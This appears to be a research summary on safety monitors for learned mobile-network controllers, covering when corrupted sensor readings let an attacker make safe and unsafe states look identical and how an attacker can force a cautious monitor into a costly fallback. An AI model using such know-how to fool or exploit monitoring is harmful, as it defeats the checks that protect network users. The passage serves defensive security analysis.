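Suppose two sensors measure the same queue and report 10 and 30 vehicles. If either may be false, nobody can tell which is right. With a third sensor and at most one false reading, any two that agree must be correct. In general, if an attacker controls $q$ measurements, the safety-relevant quantity must still be recoverable after removing any $2q$ measurements. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the monitor to work. If the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical measurements, and no detector can tell them apart,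 however much data it learned from. An earlier detector for poisoned O-RAN data caught between 62% and 99% of attacks, depending on how much the attacker exaggerated the values, but such results don't apply when the measurements are identical.

The monitor needs less information if it only has to recognise danger. In the example network, it could tolerate one corrupted measurement when it had to recover the full state, two when it had to detect an outage at a cell, and three when it had to track total load. Adding three trusted counters inside the base station raised the limit for outage detection from two to six. However, an error of a fraction of a percent in a model fitted to data could change the calculated limit threefold.

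A cautious monitor can consider every state consistent with the measurements and switch to a fallback whenever any such state is unsafe. It catches every danger the model covers, but an attacker who can push the network close to the safety boundary can force the switch. If the fallback in the mobile network were the strongest-cell rule, switching would lower coverage from about 0.31 to 0.2 gigabits per second. This 35% loss is larger than any reported from false readings against the learned controller, and the rule would still depend on the same readings.
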